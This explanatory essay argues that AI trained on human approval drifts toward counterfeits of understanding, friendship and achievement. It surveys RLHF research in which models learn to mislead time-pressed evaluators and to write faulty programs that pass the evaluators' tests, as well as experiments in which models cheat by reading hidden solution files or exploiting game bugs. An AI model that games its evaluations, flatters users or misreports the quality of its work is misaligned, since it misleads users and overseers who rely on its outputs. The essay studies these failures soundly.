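# Why systems trained on human approval may produce cheap counterfeits of friendship, understanding and achievement

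## The argument and the terms it uses

Approval optimization is the training or selection of an AI system by how highly people, or a model of people, rate what it does. Chatbot developers rely on it because much of what they want, such as sound advice or a clear explanation, cannot be tested automatically, whereas people can immediately say which of two answers they prefer. One worry is that a system rated on people's impressions may give them only the impression of friendship, understanding or achievement. These goods take a lot to produce, and people can easily believe they have them when they do not.

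Suppose that a woman is about to put her savings into a friend's restaurant and asks for advice. One adviser spends the evening on the accounts, finds that the forecast leaves out a rent increase, and takes her through the sums until she sees the mistake herself. She goes home tired and a little annoyed. Another adviser listens warmly, restates her reasons in better order and tells her how carefully she has thought about the decision, so she leaves feeling understood. If someone asks her that night to rate the conversation, she may rate the warm adviser as highly as the careful one, or higher, even though the warm adviser did much less work. But she learns about the rent only from the careful adviser, and after the warm conversation she has no way of telling that she missed something.

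No canonical statement of the general argument seems to exist, and its parts come from different authors. It runs in five steps:

1. Genuine goods are costly. Friendship, understanding and achievement take time, effort, attention or sacrifice from somebody.
2. The judge, meaning whoever or whatever gives the rating, sees only some of the features that make these goods valuable.
3. Supplying only the features that the judge sees is cheaper than supplying all of them.
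4. Approval training favours whatever earns approval at the least cost.
5. The system's behaviour therefore drifts towards counterfeits, including kinds that its training data hardly contain.

The claims that these goods take effort and are partly hidden belong to ethics and psychology. The claim that a partial copy takes less effort is nearly a matter of arithmetic. If the judge would pass the genuine good, then producing it is one way to pass, so the easiest way to pass cannot take more effort. The step about training is less obvious, because a rating records how much someone liked an answer but not how much effort it took to produce. The conclusion is a prediction that experiments can test. It is surprising because a model learns its first habits from text in which the counterfeit may be rare.

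### The terms

A judge may be a user who presses a thumbs-up button, a paid annotator, or a program that predicts what such people would say. The same word covers all three because the argument depends only on what the judge can detect. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), judges had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question was correct. The question concerned a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), and the judges also saw which answer a model had chosen and its argument for that choice. Few people can read a passage that long in three minutes, so these judges had to rely on the argument.

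A genuine good has all the features that make it valuable, whether or not the judge can see them. A friend's loyalty, for example, includes what the friend would do if the other person could no longer return favours, which may go untested for decades. A counterfeit lacks one of those features, but the judge still rates it as the genuine good. A birthday message from a customer database is a counterfeit if the recipient takes it as a sign that somebody remembered. Something can be a counterfeit even if nobody intends to deceive the judge, and the warm adviser may believe all of the praise.

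The cost asymmetry is the gap between what it takes to produce a genuine good and what it takes to produce a counterfeit that passes as genuine. How long the gap lasts depends on where the cost of the genuine good comes from. A constitutive cost is effort, time or sacrifice without which the good would not be that good, such as the miles a marathon runner runs. An incidental cost is one that a better method or different circumstances could remove without loss, such as the runner's long drive to the start. If understanding is hard to gain mainly because explanations are bad, a good AI tutor narrows the gap by making real understanding easier to gain. Where the cost is constitutive, no invention can reduce what the genuine good requires below that cost, while counterfeits can keep getting easier to produce. The argument is therefore strongest for goods whose cost is largely constitutive, and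 how much of each good's cost is constitutive is open to dispute.

Whether something is a counterfeit depends on who judges it. For their programming task, Wen and colleagues recruited students of computer science or electronic engineering as judges. The students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write and run tests. In a pilot study, such judges wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The benchmark that supplied the problems has about 34 tests for each, which people wrote without a time limit. A program that works on small inputs but fails on large ones can be a counterfeit to a student, who may think it is correct, but not to someone who runs the full set of tests. After training, the model produced partly incorrect programs that passed every test its evaluators had designed.

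A counterfeit can also fool an automatic measure without fooling people. Wen and colleagues list an older system that learned to score well on ROUGE, an automatic measure that compares a summary with a reference text, by writing summaries that people could barely read. The claim that friendship or understanding is "easy to fake" is therefore incomplete without saying who or what would be fooled, for how long, and despite what checks.

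### Goods that only seem present

The definition of a genuine good assumes that a person can lack a good even when everything seems to them exactly as if they had it. The best-known support for this assumption is a thought experiment in Robert Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974). Nozick imagined neuropsychologists who could stimulate someone's brain so that the person seemed to be writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book, while actually floating in a tank with electrodes attached. He asked whether one should plug in for life. His three examples roughly correspond to achievement, friendship and understanding.

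Nozick thought that few people would want to plug into the experience machine, which suggests that something matters to them besides how their lives feel. In an interview with the New Statesman (2025), the philosopher Roger Crisp described Nozick's view of the good life as one in which "you have to be in contact with reality". On this view, people value actually writing a novel or being generous, not merely believing that they have written one or are generous.

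The thought experiment supports only one part of the argument. It relies on the reader's reluctance to enter the tank, but a hedonist, for whom only pleasure matters, can accept the offer and would have no reason to call a perfectly convincing friendship counterfeit. Cost also plays no part in the thought experiment. Nozick's machine would presumably be very expensive, whereas the argument about approval depends on the illusion being cheap. And the person in the tank can never discover the illusion, while most chatbot users can at least ask someone else or wait to see what happens to the restaurant.

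### Three rewards

The most common form of approval optimization for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect human evaluations of a set of outputs, often by asking which of two answers is better. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those evaluations, and adjust the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The oracle reward, $R^*$, represents what developers truly want, such as a program that works. Determining it typically requires experts with no time limit, which costs too much for training at scale. The human reward, $R^{\text{human}}$, is the rating that people give in practice, typically alone and under time pressure. It reflects their weaknesses, since people overlook subtle errors and approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering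 or long. The training reward, $R^{\text{train}}$, is the only one that acts on the model directly. It is an automatic substitute for the human rating, usually the reward model's prediction, and developers use it because they cannot afford to have a person rate every output during training.

Each replacement saves money but can change what the system is trained to do. Wen and colleagues measured the size of this change in the programming task. They had too few human ratings to fit a reward model, so they built a substitute that gave a program full marks if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, this crude score correlated with the human verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as the human judges correlated with one another (0.63). Actual correctness correlated with the human verdicts at only 0.49, so the two easy tests predicted those verdicts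 better than correctness did. A system trained to please such judges perfectly can still write many incorrect programs.

### Christiano's contrasts

The worry that optimization drives measured appearances and real outcomes apart is older than RLHF. Its best-known statement for AI is a post by Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, who remarked in it that none of his concerns were novel. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, begins with a voter called Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many appeals and keep the ones that work, or build a model of Bob and search it for whatever will move him. Someone who wants to help Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice cannot proceed by trial and error, because no quick result shows whether Alice would help to create the society that Bob wants. The helper has to understand why a given piece of advice does good.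 Christiano lists five such contrasts:

| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping that person find out what is true |
| Making someone feel less uncertain | Adding to what that person knows |
| Raising reported satisfaction with life | Helping someone to live well |
| Lowering the number of reported crimes | Preventing crime |
| Increasing wealth on paper | Increasing real control over resources |

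The case of the two advisers illustrates the pair about uncertainty and knowledge. The list doesn't include friendship or achievement, though similar pairs are easy to write for them. In 2025, researchers directly measured the persuasion side of the first pair. Stafford's *Language models are persuasive* describes two studies, by Lin and colleagues in *Nature* and Hackenburg and colleagues in *Science*, in which dialogues with language models shifted people's positions on political questions. Both measured persuasion as the shift in position from before the dialogue to after it, which an experimenter can record as soon as the conversation ends. The size of the shift doesn't show whether the participant has come any closer to the truth.

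Christiano's explanation in the 2019 post is that machine learning can search a huge number of strategies for achieving any goal that gives quick, clear feedback. The idea that appearances are also easier to produce comes from an earlier post of his, which Carl Shulman quotes in the comments on *What failure looks like*. In it, Christiano considers a system rewarded according to how people score the observations its sensors are predicted to deliver. He argues that far fewer constraints apply to what reaches the sensors than to the world itself, so the system can produce desirable-looking results much more easily by controlling the sensors. This is the third of the five steps, applied to sensors instead of friendship.

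### Doubts about the scenario

Christiano used these contrasts to describe a gradual failure, the first of two scenarios in the post. In it, police forces come to produce a false sense of security, companies profit by manipulating customers, and investors receive reports of influence they do not have. For a while, people notice the problems and fix the measures. Eventually the fixes become too complex for human reasoning and require trial and error, which again optimizes for something easy to measure.

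In *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, the pseudonymous writer Grue_Slinky doubted that this was likely enough to worry about and offered three objections, without claiming that any was decisive. The first was that people over-apply a new tool, then notice and stop. For example, George Dantzig invented a fast method for solving linear optimization problems in the late 1940s and used it to compute his own diet. The answer included 500 gallons of vinegar, and when he excluded vinegar, he got 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more attempts, he went back to eating sensibly. The second objection was that no sign of the scenario was visible at the end of the 2010s, although machine learning was already widely used. Third, Grue_Slinky asked why ease of measurement should matter more than the technology's other limits, such as its need for very large data sets.

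One reply was that the scenario concerns a world in which AI runs most of the economy, for which history offers little precedent. On this view, the disputes over biased classifiers were early evidence, since nobody can measure fairness directly, and progress would probably overcome the other limits sooner than this one. Another reply was that Dantzig could decline the vinegar, while newer systems act on the world and make subtler mistakes.

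Subtlety matters most for counterfeits. Dantzig was a competent judge of dinner and saw at once that the diet was absurd. His case is good evidence that people reject results they can see are bad, but it doesn't show what they do when the flaws are hidden. The objection that evidence is missing has also weakened since 2019. Wen and colleagues found that RLHF substantially raised human approval but barely raised correctness in all three of their set-ups, though they used small models and judges who were short of time.

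Shulman raised a different objection, that the middle ground was unstable. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo harms such as feeds that maximize clicks, while people who had lost the power to do so would lose almost everything. Christiano had conceded earlier in the exchange that the period his first scenario describes might look brief to an outsider. His median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. He presented the scenario as the most plausible form of failure if it came, with systems that avoid overt disasters and keep producing evidence that looks fine.

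The five-step argument assumes much less than that scenario. It concerns only what one system does under one judge, so it could hold for a companion chatbot or a homework tutor in a society that never loses control of anything. Shulman's remedy is still relevant, because if better AI also gives judges better ways of checking, counterfeits become harder to produce and the drift towards them may slow or stop.

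## Why passing a judge can cost less than producing the real thing

The cheapest way to pass a judge can never cost more than the cheapest genuine good that passes. The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose that a producer can make any item $x$ from some range of possibilities at a cost $c(x)$. Let $G$ be the set of genuine items and $P$ the set of items that pass. The items that are genuine and also pass make up the overlap $G \cap P$, and all of them belong to $P$. Therefore

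$$\min_{x \in P} c(x) \;\le\; \min_{x \in G \cap P} c(x),$$

as long as at least one genuine item passes. In the same way, a shopper who can use every shop in town never has to pay more than one who can use only the shops on the high street.

The right-hand side of the inequality leaves out genuine items that fail the judge's test. A builder might make a house safe but leave all the plaster bare. This may cost less than any house that would satisfy an owner who looks only at the paint, and the inequality does not rule that out.

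The two sides can also be equal. If every counterfeit that passes costs more than the genuine good, then the cheapest item in $P$ is genuine, and honest work is the cheapest way to win approval. So the proof shows only that passing costs no more than being genuine and passing. The argument about approval requires passing to cost strictly less, and whether it does depends on the good and the judge.

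### What a strict gap requires

Suppose that an item has visible features $v$ and hidden features $h$. The judge passes anything with the right visible features, $v^*$, while the genuine good also needs the right hidden features, $h^*$. The gap is then

$$c(v^*, h^*) - \min_h c(v^*, h).$$

It is greater than zero only if some cheaper set of hidden features is compatible with $v^*$. In practice, the hidden feature must add a cost beyond that of the visible features, and the producer must be able to leave it out without changing them.

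Faking a product saves money only if the maker can leave out something expensive and still pass the buyer's test. Someone choosing a novel in a shop may look at three pages and take the other three hundred on trust, but a printer who already has the text saves almost nothing by leaving those pages blank. A climber who tests a rope by hanging from it can't see the fibres inside, and strong fibres may be expensive, but a rope made without them will fail the test.

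In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, some faulty programs passed the evaluators' tests. This shows that a model can drop correctness and still produce work that looks right to its judges, but it does not show how much effort the model saves.

### A house repair

Suppose a genuine repair to an old house costs $72,000: $2,000 for a good visible finish, $10,000 for sound materials and $60,000 for hidden structural work.

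| What the judge checks | Cheapest repair that passes | Saving on the genuine repair |
|---|---|---|
| Finish | 2 | 70 |
| Finish and materials | 12 | 60 |
| Finish, materials and structure | 72 | 0 |

When an owner starts checking materials too, she doubles the number of features she checks, but the builder can still save 60 of the original 70. If she had checked the structure instead, the cheapest repair that passes would have cost 62. The builder's saving therefore depends on how much of the cost lies in the features she checks. An extra check can never make passing cheaper, because it can only rule out repairs that would otherwise have passed.

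These figures assume that the builder can supply each feature separately. But if fresh plaster cracks within days unless the timber behind it is sound, an owner who looks only at the finish gets the materials too, as long as she waits a week before paying. The cheapest repair that satisfies her then costs 12.

The gap also shrinks when the genuine repair gets cheaper. If a new method cuts the cost of the structural work from 60 to 15, the genuine repair costs 27, and a purely cosmetic job saves 25 instead of 70. The owner loses nothing, because the structural cost is incidental.

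### Buyers who cannot see quality

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) is the classic economic study of hidden quality. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), in its background paper for that year's economics prize, called it probably the most important single contribution to the economics of information. A lemon is a bad used car. Sellers know which cars are lemons but buyers do not, so buyers will pay only what an average car is worth to them. Owners of good cars may then refuse to sell, which lowers the average quality of the cars for sale and therefore the price buyers will pay.

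The same thing can happen to builders. Suppose an owner values a genuine repair at 100 and a cosmetic one at 10, and half of all builders do each kind. If she cannot tell them apart, a repair is worth 55 to her on average, so honest builders, who need 72 to cover their costs, leave the market. The owner then expects a cosmetic job and offers at most 10, which still leaves a profit for a builder who spends 2. She and an honest builder lose the gain of 28 they could have shared. Lecture notes from MIT stress this kind of loss, in which trades that everyone would have agreed to with full information never happen. But honest builders would stay if they made up at least 69% of all builders, because the average repair would then be worth 72 to the owner.

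Honest builders suffer in this market even if nobody is fooled. The owner knows she may get a bad repair, so she lowers her offer, and she has no way to reward honest work. A judge in approval training may be less wary and give a counterfeit full marks, but general suspicion would not solve the problem either. If a rater takes two points off every answer because some are probably wrong, their ranking stays the same, and training still does not favor the right ones.

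Economists use the term credence good for something whose quality buyers cannot check even after using it, such as a repair to a part that may never have needed repairing. A used car is different because its faults show in time. *AI as a Credence Good* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, applies the idea to AI services. Users can see the price, the interface and the speed, but they often cannot tell how reliable the answers were or how much a mistake eventually harmed them.

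The preprint models two firms that each choose between a low-quality and a high-quality system. The better system makes fewer errors but is slower and costs more to provide. A firm that offers it can pay for truthful certification, but only some users understand the certificate. Under some conditions, the only stable outcome is that both firms offer low quality, even though people would be better off if one offered high quality. The result is theoretical and derived for a market with prices, but it is relevant here because even a certificate that is always truthful may fail to protect quality if too few users understand it.

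### Paying for the task that someone can measure

In the lemons market, honest producers leave. A single producer who stays can also change what they do. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied workers who have several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure well. A stripped-down version shows the mechanism. A teacher spends $t_1$ hours preparing pupils for a test and $t_2$ hours encouraging their curiosity. Both kinds of work are equally tiring, and she earns

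$$\text{pay} = \alpha + \beta t_1,$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed salary and $\beta$ is a bonus for each hour's worth of test results. Moving an hour from curiosity to test preparation raises her pay by $\beta$ and leaves her no more tired. If she cares only about pay and effort, any positive bonus, however small, leads her to stop encouraging curiosity altogether.

A worker who has two tasks and no bonus has no financial reason to neglect either, and a little professional pride may be enough for her to do both. Holmstrom and Milgrom used this to explain why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when good measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentives. A strong response to a bonus can make matters worse, because workers take the extra effort from work the employer cannot measure.

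Researchers now apply this result to AI. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists it among the economic models closely related to the problem of specifying an AI system's reward. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) treats the developer as the employer, the AI system as the worker and the reward model as the incomplete measure of performance. A developer can often calculate how a reward model responds to each kind of effort, because the model's structure is known and often differentiable, whereas an employer usually cannot see exactly how a performance measure responds. The paper uses this to derive a distortion index, which developers could in principle calculate before they release the system. For each dimension of quality, the index predicts whether training will lead the system to put too much or too little effort into it, and how severe the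 distortion will be relative to other dimensions.

The paper also calls reward hacking "a structural inevitability" whenever the true objective has more dimensions than the evaluation. That conclusion holds only if the system can neglect the unmeasured dimensions without lowering its score, which was not true of the strength of the climber's rope. The paper further claims that evaluation covers a shrinking share of quality as AI agents use more tools. It assumes that the dimensions of quality grow with the combinations of tools, while the number of tests grows at most in proportion to the number of tools. Going from ten tools to twenty raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190, while the number of tests at most doubles. But one check of the final result can cover many combinations. For example, a traveller can confirm with the airline that her booking exists without knowing which tools the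 agent used to make it.

### When omitted features drain away

In the repair example, the judge either passes or fails the work, so a builder with 72 to spend can put 2 into the finish and nothing into the structure, and keep the other 70. Approval training usually rewards higher ratings without setting a pass mark. If the builder's rating kept rising with the quality of the finish, and the budget were fixed at 72, the builder would spend all of it on the finish and still nothing on the structure.

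*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) analyses a general version of the problem with a rising score. In its model, the state of the world has $L$ attributes, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, and a person cares about all of them. Her utility $U(s)$ rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited, so only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible, and $C$ also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a lowest possible value, $b_i$. The person gives a robot a substitute objective, or proxy, that depends on only $J$ of the attributes, where $J < L$. The robot then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go, or keeps raising it without limit.

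Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could lower a missing attribute a little and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes, so the proxy would not yet be at its maximum.

An attribute at its minimum may still be tolerable. The second theorem gives the condition for serious harm, which is that for every level of utility $u$, the set of possible states at least that good is closed and bounded. Loosely, a large enough change to the world in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. If the condition holds, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually leaves the person below any given $u$, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the condition does not hold, there is no such general guarantee.

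One way to meet the condition involves what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call sensitivity, which is roughly the utility that a person gains from an attribute for each extra unit of resources:

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}.$$

Suppose an attribute's sensitivity keeps falling towards zero as the attribute grows. Each further improvement to the finish then benefits the owner less, while each cut to the structure harms them at least as much as the last. This is enough to meet the condition, given two technical assumptions about the form of $U$ and $C$.

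Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall utility is the sum of the four, and the squares of the four may not add up to more than 100, which stands for users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose that those two start at 2 each, and diversity and well-being at 6 each:

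| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Overall utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while overall utility rises to 20, the highest total the constraint allows, and then falls below its starting value. A designer who checked halfway would have had good reason to be pleased. The loss in this version is modest because no attribute falls below zero, whereas unlimited losses require attributes that can fall far lower.

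The theorems rest on strong assumptions. The robot must optimize a fixed proxy all the way to the end, and the table shows how much difference stopping early can make. Raising one attribute must always use up resources, so the model excludes features that come automatically with the visible ones. The robot can also lower any attribute to its minimum in order to raise any other, so the model assumes that a producer can drop hidden features without spoiling the visible ones. The model therefore shows how bad the result can be where that assumption holds, but not how often it holds.

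Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid the harm. If the robot somehow keeps every omitted attribute constant, a suitably built proxy rises only when real utility rises. The person can also step in at regular intervals to change the proxy or switch the robot off. If she knows nothing about how the robot behaves, she can do no better than switch it off immediately, which guarantees that nothing changes. If it sacrifices omitted attributes only to raise those in the proxy, she can do better by putting the attributes that currently matter most into the proxy, letting the robot make a small improvement and then choosing again.

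That second remedy depends on what the person can see. In the model, she observes the whole state of the world before each decision but has difficulty writing all of it into an objective. An owner who can see that her beams are thinning can add them to the builder's instructions. If she sees only paint, she doesn't know that the instructions need changing, and this is how counterfeits arise.

### What it costs to look

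How much a judge sees depends partly on what inspection costs. Suppose an engineer charges 5 to inspect the structure, but the owner will spend only 3 on inspections. The owner can still judge only the paint, even though a better judge was available. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026), a working paper on artificial general intelligence, builds a model of the whole economy around this kind of decision, with AI agents doing more and more of the work.

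For each task $i$, they define a cost to automate and a cost to verify:

$$c_A(i) = \frac{\mathcal{H}_i}{K_C\,(A + K_{IP})}, \qquad c_H(i) = w(S_{nm}) \cdot \frac{t_{fb}(i)}{S_{nm}}.$$

In the first equation, $\mathcal{H}_i$ is the complexity of the task, $K_C$ is computing power, $A$ is public knowledge and $K_{IP}$ is private knowledge, such as a firm's own data. Doubling the computing power halves the cost. In the second, $t_{fb}$ is the time before the true outcome is known. This ranges from milliseconds for an error that stops a program from compiling to years for an investment in a new company. $S_{nm}$ is the checker's experience and $w$ is the checker's wage. Experienced people check faster but charge more. If wages rise in proportion to experience to the power of 1.5, a checker with four times the experience costs twice as much for the same task.

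A firm gains from automating a task if $c_A$ is below the wage it would otherwise pay, and can afford to verify the result if $c_H$ is below a budget $B$. This gives four kinds of task:

| | Verification affordable | Verification too expensive |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

The measurability gap, $\Delta m = m_A - m_H$, is the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that people can afford to verify. It can understate the share of risky tasks, which are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, because tasks with the opposite traits offset them. If six of ten tasks are cheap to automate and six are affordable to verify, but only three are both, the gap is zero even though three tasks are risky. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this problem and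 use $m_A - s_v$ for the risky share, where $s_v$ is the share of tasks in the safe zone, meaning those that are both cheap to automate and affordable to verify.

Output from the risky zone may be fine. The part that isn't is what they call "counterfeit utility": work that passes automated tests, meets its targets and brings in revenue for a while, but does not do what people wanted from it. One of their examples is a tutoring system that keeps students engaged and satisfied by subtly giving them answers, when they would learn more from working on the problems. Another is a fund that earns steady returns by taking on a hidden risk of collapse. They measure the total as

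$$X_A = (1 - \tau)(1 - s_v)L_a,$$

where $L_a$ is the amount of work that AI agents do, $\tau$ is how closely the agents follow human intentions, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $s_v$ now means the verified share of the agents' work. If agents do 1,000 units of work, of which people can verify 60%, and $\tau$ is 0.9, then 40 units are counterfeit.

Catalini and colleagues expect the measurability gap to widen, because computing power can grow much faster than human experience. Automation may even reduce that experience by taking over the junior jobs in which people acquire it. Firms can use AI to check AI cheaply, but a checker with the same blind spots as the system it checks will miss the same errors. They also predict a lemons market for the work of AI agents, in which buyers cannot tell carefully verified output from reckless output. MIT Sloan, in its account of the paper, describes people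 reviewing AI output line by line while the systems produce more code than anyone can realistically audit, and notes that the code often ships anyway. Some complex work is still easy to check, however. For example, a mathematician can confirm a proof without knowing how a system found it.

Catalini and colleagues did not estimate the equations of their theoretical model from data, and they chose the values behind the curves in their figures for illustration. They cite outside findings that fit their model, including a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and reports from Google's DORA team that link greater use of AI to less stable software delivery. Neither finding measures the cost of verification or how much output is counterfeit. It is also unclear how to measure $\tau$ across an economy.

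The argument about approval requires unsound output to be cheaper to make than sound output. The model cannot show this because it gives each task a single cost to automate, whether or not the output is sound. It explains why people might stop looking at some features, but not why leaving those features out would lower the cost. That saving needs a separate explanation, which the structural work provides in the repair example.

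### Cheap goods and expensive frauds

One objection is that many genuine things are easy to produce, while many frauds take a lot of work. A local can give a visitor correct directions to the station in ten seconds, but would need longer to invent a convincing wrong route. A forger may spend months on a painting in the style of a minor artist whose real works sell for very little. A penalty for getting caught, or a signal that only an honest producer can easily send, can also make counterfeiting riskier or harder than producing the real thing.

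The objection doesn't contradict the inequality. If every counterfeit is harder to produce than the genuine good, the easiest thing that passes is genuine and the two sides are equal. But the inequality doesn't establish that faking is generally easier, as the objection shows. Even for one kind of good, whether faking is easier can vary from case to case. The careful adviser needed an evening with the restaurant's accounts to find the missing rent increase. Had the landlord's letter been on top of the pile, good advice would have taken a minute, and the warm adviser would have saved almost nothing by skipping the work.

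To show that a particular good has a large gap, one therefore has to say which features the judge misses, how much they would add to the cost and whether the visible features would survive without them. The gap also depends on the number of copies. Suppose a dishonest builder spends 1,000 developing a way to hide cracks and then 2 on each cosmetic repair, while an honest repair costs 72. The first fake costs 1,002, but fifteen fakes cost 1,030 in total, compared with 1,080 for fifteen honest repairs. Similarly, a developer pays once to train a chatbot and can then use it in millions of conversations, so an imitation that would be too expensive for any individual to stage for one person may cost very little per user. Whether training moves towards the cheaper option is a separate question.

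## How cost reaches an optimizer that is paid only in approval

When the woman with the restaurant plan rates her two advisers, her ratings don't show that one of them spent an evening on the accounts. The scores used in reinforcement learning don't show effort either. In a common version, a language model produces several answers to a request, a judge scores them, and the training algorithm makes the answers that scored above average more likely and the others less likely. If careful answers and low-effort ones get the same score on average, the algorithm has no tendency to replace one kind with the other.

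The argument about approval therefore requires that the amount of work an answer takes affect its score or its chance of being scored. This can happen in four ways. Developers can penalize the model for length, time or computation. Careful work can fail more often because it is hard. The model can find an easy strategy earlier in training, so it gets reinforced sooner. And when time is limited, quick attempts leave room for more attempts.

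Suppose that an honest attempt at a task takes 20 minutes and wins approval 60% of the time, while a counterfeit takes 2 minutes and wins approval 70% of the time. Each approval is worth 1, and the developer charges 0.005 a minute. The net rewards are

$$0.60 - 0.005 \times 20 = 0.50 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.70 - 0.005 \times 2 = 0.69.$$

The counterfeit leads by 0.19. Its higher approval rate accounts for 0.10 of this and the charge for 0.09, so it would still lead if the developer dropped the charge. The lead depends on the numbers:

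| Honest approval | Counterfeit approval | Charge per minute | Honest net reward | Counterfeit net reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 70% | 0 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.005 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 95% | 70% | 0.005 | 0.85 | 0.69 |

With the charge in place, honest work overtakes the counterfeit once it wins approval more than 79% of the time, so a model that gets better at the real task can reverse the drift toward the counterfeit. But the drift can return if the charge rises. Even at 95% approval, honest work falls behind when the charge is above about 0.014 a minute.

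### Charges for length and time

Developers often do charge for effort, because long answers are expensive to produce and keep users waiting. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the usual method, a length penalty, which combines a reward for accuracy with a deduction for long responses. Cursor, a company that makes coding software, gives its formula in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026):

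$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}.$$

Here $x$ is a weighted sum of the amount of text the model produces, the amount of text its tools return, the number of tool calls and the number of turns, while $k$ and $q$ set the shape of the curve. With $k = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, the first three units of $x$ add 2 to the penalty, and the next five add another 2. Cursor chose a curve that flattens so that the model would answer easy requests quickly but could still work for a long time on hard ones.

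A penalty can also be less obvious. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) reduce a reward slightly the later it arrives, which they interpret as a small penalty per token. If the reward shrinks by 0.01% with each token, a correct answer keeps about 90% of its value after 1,000 tokens and 37% after 10,000.

Much of what such charges remove is waste. NVIDIA's *DLER* (2025) used a simple length limit, together with changes to the training method, to cut the output of reasoning models by more than 70%, with higher accuracy than any earlier method it compared. Most of that length was evidently an incidental cost. A charge can also go too far. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) shows why a fixed charge makes a model stop reasoning too soon. If accuracy at length $L$ is $A(L)$ and each token costs $\lambda$, the reward is highest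 where

$$A'(L) = \lambda,$$

which is before accuracy has stopped rising.

If approval replaces accuracy in the same formula, work that improves an answer in ways the judge cannot see adds nothing to the score. Any penalty on that work, however small, therefore lowers the score, and training discourages it. Without a penalty, training neither encourages nor discourages it.

Some developers charge only for success. In *FrogNano* (2026), a coding model pays nothing extra for long failures, while a successful attempt of $n$ tokens earns

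$$R = 1 - \alpha \ln(n/N)$$

once it exceeds a free allowance of $N$ tokens. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a success ten times as long as the allowance earns 0.77. This protects exploration, but it doesn't protect honest work from a counterfeit that the judge accepts, because the counterfeit counts as a shorter success. Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, instead lower the charge on problems that the model seldom solves. That would shrink the gap in the worked example towards 0.10. If the judge counts counterfeits as solutions, though, a problem with many counterfeits looks easy and the charge goes back up.

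Training on approval can also make answers longer if nothing penalizes length. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that reward models reliably give longer answers higher scores, whether or not they are more helpful. But length is a poor measure of the work a good answer takes. An adviser can fill three pages with encouragement more easily than find one missing rent increase. A length penalty might even discourage a counterfeit that depends on padding.

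### Hard work that fails

In the second row of the table there is no penalty for effort, but the counterfeit still scores higher because honest work more often fails to win approval. Effort lowers the score in this way only when laborious work is also unreliable. Copying out a telephone directory takes a long time but rarely goes wrong, so the effort would not lower its score in this way.

On very hard tasks, failure can stop a model from learning the honest method. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that if the rewards for a given input hardly vary, the expected update from that input is close to zero. If a model makes eight attempts at a problem and all of them fail, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing. Now suppose that seven honest attempts fail and one counterfeit passes. If passing earns 1 and failing earns 0, the average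 reward is 1/8, so the counterfeit scores 7/8 above average and each honest attempt 1/8 below. Training then makes the counterfeit more likely and the honest attempts less likely, although some of them may have been nearly right.

Experiments mostly fit this account. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), every unmonitored training run on hard coding problems ended in reward hacking, compared with 60% of runs on easier ones. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tested five already trained models on word games and puzzles. The models could cheat by opening a file where the solution was hidden or by exploiting a bug in the game's code. In most combinations of model and game, cheating increased as the games got harder. Explicitly telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating but did not eliminate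 it. Because Roth and colleagues did not train the models, they could observe when the models cheated but not how the habit arose.

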